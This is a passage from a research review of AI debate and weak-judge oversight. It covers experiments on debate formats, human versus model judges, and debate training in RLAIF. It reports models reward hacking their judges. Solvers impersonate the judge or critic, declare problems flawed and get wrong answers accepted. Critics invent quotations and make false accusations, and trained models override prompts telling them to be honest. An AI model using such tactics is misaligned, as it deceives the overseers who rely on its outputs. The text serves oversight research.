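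Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a weakness and calculated how much it could explain. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the actual difference was 14 points. They also used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions a judge approves minus the share of wrong ones it approves. Any random judge scores zero. By this measure, debate still beat consultancy significantly in the same five pairings.

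Macro-F1 exaggerates some of the gains, however. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, it rose by 15.5 points while plain accuracy rose by only 2.5. Accuracy rose by about 11 points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 for the same Qwen pair on code.

Michael also objected that this isn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Debate matters for oversight because it is supposed to work even when a capable model tries to mislead its judge, but the critic in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they planned to train models in both cooperative and zero-sum versions. Another commenter noted that every judge came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may share blind spots.

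### Competition and cooperation between debaters

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared cooperative and adversarial debate. The task was to decide whether a GPT-4 response, such as a maths problem it had been asked to write, contained a mistake. The two debaters argued for opposite verdicts in the competitive format and tried to agree in the consensus format. In the collaborative format, they looked for evidence the other had missed, conceded good points and supported their claims with quotations that a program checked. One of the two debating models also served as the judge.

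They measured performance by F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to finding every mistake. The table shows average scores over ten runs, multiplied by 100.

| Debater and judge | Other debater | Better of the two alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
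| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate was far worse than one model working alone. In the transcripts, debaters misread the requirements to suit their side and made overconfident claims. Collaborative debate beat the better model in three of the four panels, by two to three points. It also beat repeated sampling from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama at the same token budget, and it beat a vote that drew on both models up to 28 times. This is one of the few comparisons in which debate still wins at matched compute, although the debate needed two different models.

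F2 is also biased toward judges that flag more responses. If half the responses contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every response would score 83. Part of the difference between formats may therefore come from how readily the judge reports a mistake. In a single run scored with ordinary F1, collaboration between GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 76.3, compared with 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They model competitive debate as "cheap talk", a game in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and each sender wants a particular verdict. This kind of game always has an equilibrium where the debaters' messages carry no information and the judge ignores them. Chen and colleagues prove that collaborative debate does at least as well as that equilibrium. But the proof compares the worst equilibrium of the competitive game with the best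 one of the collaborative game, and it assumes that collaborators want to inform the judge, which an instruction to cooperate can't guarantee.

These results are awkward for oversight because critics help most when they are free to agree and have no stake in the verdict, whereas debate was supposed to work between opponents who have a stake in it.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues kept the opposing sides and compared human judges with language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements about science or technology, one true and one false. One pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights, or funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

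The study analysed 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), as 19 people switched from a wrong choice to a right one and four did the reverse. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The 92 people started below chance, partly because the experimenters had balanced the group so that about half held a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their final score has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%, so it doesn't rule out guessing. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. The combined results are more convincing, since accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is above chance.

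Language models started much higher and changed less consistently. The table shows their accuracy when the experimenters gave them no belief to start from.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
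| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

GPT-5.2 is the only model with a significant gain, and Gemma the only one with a significant loss. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point fall could be due to chance. The small models can't meet the condition of checking what they read, because they favored whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

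Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt asked the model both to stay in character and to change its mind for good reasons, so these results may depend more on how models handle conflicting instructions than on persuasion.

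When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after reading the debate, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it's unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped.

The contrast in the paper's title refers to how much judges improved, not who judged better. People finished at about 58%, while GPT-4o scored 86% before it had read anything. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, while the participants could not look anything up and had to rely on the debaters. If so, the human gain resembles the gain from a hidden text in 2024, although nobody deliberately hid anything here.

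### Whether a judge exceeded the strongest model

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judges rule on a solution and never improve it, so the fair comparison is with the verdicts of the stronger model acting as critic. On logic, Gemini 3 Flash made 10 errors in 120 verdicts after a debate, and its critic made 11. Opus 4.5 made 23 errors in 119, and its critic made 26. Both judges made slightly fewer errors than their critics, but the differences are too small to be meaningful. On code, Qwen3.5-35B judged 12.1% of solutions wrongly, and its critic 10.7%.

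The gpt-oss judge was wrong on 16.9% of solutions, compared with 20.3% for its larger critic, gpt-oss-120B. But the judge was wrong on only 16.7% when it saw just the solution, so its advantage did not come from debate. The judge was also told to check more carefully than the critic was, and the critic might have matched it under the same instructions.

Carro and colleagues did not measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 itself would have picked the true statement, so it is unknown whether a weaker judge exceeded it in their study. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one weaker judge did exceed the strongest model in the debate. Llama-3.1-70B had an F2 of 77.3 alone and 83.1 after a collaborative debate with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 81.0 alone. But Llama was also one of the debaters, so it had contributed evidence of its own.

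The most informative case used Qwen3.5-122B in every role. As a judge reading only the solution, the model scored 0.801 on code. With a critique from another copy of itself, it scored 0.847, so the panel beat a single judge call to the same model. But the copy that wrote the critique had already reached its own verdicts, which scored about 0.86. A single call with the critic's prompt would therefore have done at least as well as the debate.

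## Training a model through debate under a weaker judge

Training a model through debate changes its weights, so it could raise the limit on what the model does in a single call, whereas holding a debate when a question arrives leaves the underlying model unchanged. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model by having it argue with a copy of itself before a weaker judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in an article with the same title that the critic serves only to make the training signal accurate, and that developers would use only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. The relevant test therefore compares the trained model's single-call accuracy with that of the same model trained without a critic.

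An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), instead trained debaters so that judges would reach better verdicts. According to Kenton and colleagues, those debaters argued over two-option reading questions and had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the training could hardly make them better at finding answers.

### Rewards from a judge, and how they go wrong

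In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. If an answer key exists, a program can check each answer against it, an approach called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). For tasks without an answer key, such as long summaries or open-ended research, *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses a language-model judge's verdicts as the reward.

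A model can get more reward from a judge by solving more problems or by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts. The second is called *reward hacking*. Zhou (2026) gives a clear example in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers, and trained on the ones it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. After training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

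Suppose the model is right with probability a, and the judge accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones. The judge then accepts

aT + (1 − a)F

of all answers. Before training this was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or about 0.716. In the run for which Zhou gives details, training raised F from 0.651 to 0.906 and left T almost unchanged. Adding more judges helped only a little. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

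One remedy that worked was making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself, and debate is meant to help a judge that can't find the answer. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject right answers to problems it gets wrong, which makes it poorly suited to training a model that is supposed to surpass it.

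### The game between solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics, where they could measure accuracy with an answer key that the training never used.

1. The solver reads a problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The program asks it eight times and averages the verdicts.
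4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared weights using both roles' rewards.

The model being trained is in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stay fixed. Both players reason privately before they write. At first, the solver gets slightly fewer problems right than the judge would, but it soon overtakes the judge.

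The baseline is the same training without the critic. To approximate an upper limit, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model with the true answers as the reward. The table shows peak accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.70% |
| Trained with the judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Trained with the judge and a critic | 74.74% |
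| Trained with true answers | 77.30% |

The paper's headline figure is the share of the gap between the baseline and true-answer training that debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This share is much less certain than the accuracies, because it divides one small difference by another. It would be 66% using the lower end of the 95% interval for true-answer training (75.85%), and 23% using the lower end of the interval for debate (73.69%). Even these intervals are too narrow, since they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. There were three baseline runs and four debate runs, which differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, but only one run with true answers. Debate's two-point lead over the baseline is probably real, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 45%.

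The debate-trained model beat its judge by about eight points, and the model trained without a critic beat the same judge by about six. So a trained model can exceed its judge without any debate, and the critic accounts for about a quarter of the margin. A judge can reward solutions it wouldn't have found itself, and the model in training had more to learn from those rewards than its starting score suggests.

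### Keeping the judge accurate

The peak figures understate the benefit of debate. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The experimenters could find the peak for the solver without a critic because they had the answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and might end up with a model well below its peak accuracy.

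To follow the judge through training, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. In an invented case with 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, a judge that accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. If the solver learns to fool the judge, and the judge then accepts 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.29, even though the share of accepted solutions rises from 75% to 94%. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline runs but held for much longer in the debate runs.

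The baseline solver learned crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The solver also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts. Kenton and colleagues tried two other defences, having the judge compare pairs of solutions and making the solver write in numbered steps, but both did worse than the plain baseline. These defences weren't aimed at impersonation, which a simple filter might have caught.

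The debate runs also trained the solver more slowly. Their learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver trained more slowly takes longer to find a hack, so some of the judge's stability may come from the slower training rather than the critic. A baseline trained at the same pace would show how much. Some evidence points against this explanation. Accuracy in the debate runs levelled off about 40% of the way through, and after that, later versions of the solver and critic no longer consistently beat earlier ones. The solver and critic seem to have stabilized, whereas if slower training had only delayed a hack, accuracy should eventually have started to decline.

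Hacks also spread easily to new problems. The gap between reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick which fools the judge on one problem will fool it on others, while mathematical skills are more specific. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar pattern in a task where models answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. A majority vote of five judges did nearly as much damage, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

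### A still weaker judge, and a reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. The baseline hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, although the reply had made no difference under the normal judge. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critic alone.

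This is better evidence for an exchange of arguments than the experiments without training, where Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique did as well as a full debate. The transcripts are less encouraging, because when the models argued in front of the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded in capital letters and made accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a reply, perhaps because the two players' bluffs partly cancelled out.

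### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The likely reason is that if the critic always wins, the solver gets zero reward for right and wrong solutions alike, so the rewards don't favour right ones.

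Limiting the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it lost reward if the text shown to the judge exceeded the limit. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players. This substantially qualifies the positive result. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that keeps the game balanced on contest problems might keep the critic from explaining a valid objection to a long piece of research.

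Prompts could not replace the limit because the rewards overrode them. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack. The same effect helped the solver when its prompt told it to give wrong answers. It started badly, but learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the usual peak, with or without a critic. In untrained debates, critics had helped most when they were free to agree, but opposed rewards seem to train them not to.

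The critic was also better at evaluating solutions than at convincing the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic based on the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Part of the remaining gap to 77.30% may therefore come from the judge, and a better debater could not close that part.

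Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics under a weaker judge. That model could already solve most of the problems, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues also describe the outcome as higher accuracy and judge hacking.

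A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training needs only a difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose a dishonest critic lowers the judge's acceptance of right solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The solver stops learning when that difference disappears, as it presumably did in the runs without a word limit. The two experiments differ in model, difficulty and training method, so it's hard to say which of these kept the judge accurate in one but not the other.

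### Training a model to use other answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains a model to take part in round-robin debates after training. It requires an answer key and uses no judge, so the model can't earn reward by misleading one. The model first writes eight solutions to a problem. In the more successful version, a program then picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both, criticises them and solves the problem again. The first and later solutions all earn a reward of +1 if they are right and −1 if they are wrong.

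The reasoning behind this starts from Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which debate leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. *Learning from Self-Debate* lets an agent add m further votes to its tally, divided among the answers according to its own critique of what it has read. Let p be its current belief in the right answer and b the number of those votes that go to the right answer on average. The critique's advantage is

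δ = b − mp,

and the expected belief after one round is

p + δ / (S + m + wn),

where S is the total of the tally, n the number of answers read and w the weight of each. If the critique divides its votes just as the agent's belief already does, δ is zero and the belief stays level.

An agent with three votes for the right answer and two for the wrong one has p = 0.6. It reads five answers, each with a weight of one, and its critique is worth two votes. If 1.6 of those two votes go to the right answer on average, δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/12 to 0.633. If only one does on average, δ is −0.2 and the expected belief falls to 0.583. Even if δ stayed at 0.4, the next two rounds would add only 0.021 and 0.015, because the tally keeps growing. As the agents grow more alike, their vote also loses value, so the model predicts an early peak followed by a decline.

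The formula makes good critiques the target of training but doesn't explain how an agent comes to have one. The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. It shows percentage accuracy averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. In each debate, five agents answered and then revised once.

| Backbone | Ordinary training: vote → debate | Debate training: vote → debate | Debate training: larger vote |
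|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 | 65.0 |

After ordinary training, debate added almost nothing to the vote over the initial answers. After debate training, it added 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points, with the largest gain for the largest model. This is the opposite of the shrinking gains that some strong models show without such training, but it is based on only three models. With Qwen3-4B, agents corrected wrong answers more often (9.4% against 5.3%) and gave up right ones less often (2.2% against 3.3%). Extra training time doesn't explain the difference, because a shorter run that used fewer resources than the ordinary training still reached 55.8% after debate, even though its initial vote was a point lower.

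The last column shows a vote among independent samples from the same debate-trained model, with 32 samples for the three contest sets and four for the MATH500 problems. This vote beat the debate with every backbone. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, the debate used as much compute as 10 to 30 samples, so the 32-sample vote had slightly more compute and the comparison isn't decisive. But on MATH500, four samples did about as well as a debate that made ten calls (88.4% against 88.2% with Qwen3-8B). The two tests also used different software, which makes small differences unreliable. Much of the benefit of debate training may come from better first answers, since Qwen3-8B's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 52.7% to 56.3%.

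The ability to benefit from debate hardly carried over to other subjects. On four sets of questions about common sense, medicine and human preferences, models trained on mathematics this way averaged 73.6% with a vote and 73.8% after debate. On the chatbot replies in HH-RLHF, they scored 48.9% after debate, no better than guessing, so practice at comparing proofs apparently did not make them better at judging conversation.

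### New ability or more reliable use of an old one

A higher score on single attempts can mean that training made an existing ability more reliable, such as by raising the chance of solving a problem from 30% to 60%, or that it added a new ability, if the original chance was effectively zero. To distinguish these cases, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares models given the same large number of attempts per problem and tests whether previously unsolved problems become solvable.

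Training should improve reliability more than it adds new ability. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, an answer key gives them the same reward, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. According to the same paper, the hardest problems provide no signal. A fallible judge does give such attempts different rewards, but only because some wrong answers are more convincing than others, and rewarding the convincing ones is how reward hacking starts.

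Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, offer direct evidence from training with true answers. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but replaced its preferred token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, even though that word supplies no mathematical knowledge. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model with token replacements solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so training had apparently made some of the original model's solutions harder to reach.

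Yue and Vance reach a similar conclusion for factual questions. Models trained with the answer key did no better on new questions than the untrained model when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed. The grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Rewarding a model for matching the majority answer from its own samples before training worked about as well as using the answer key, and it required no judge. Recalling a capital city is a very different task from a long proof, but this reward would be a valuable baseline for debate training.

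Others disagree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks lets a model combine them into new chains of reasoning, and cites studies in which trained models solved more problems even when allowed many attempts. If each of five steps succeeds 20% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, but at 80% per step it succeeds about a third of the time. Whether this is a new ability or five existing ones made reliable depends partly on how many attempts we count.

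Kenton and colleagues report only the accuracy of single attempts, which fits either account. To decide between them, researchers would need to give the initial model and each trained model several hundred attempts at every new problem, then read the successful solutions to exclude lucky guesses. Debate would have added ability if the debate-trained model solved problems that neither the initial model nor the model trained without a critic ever solved. If the initial model also solved those problems, debate training would have raised the frequency of solutions the initial model could already produce.
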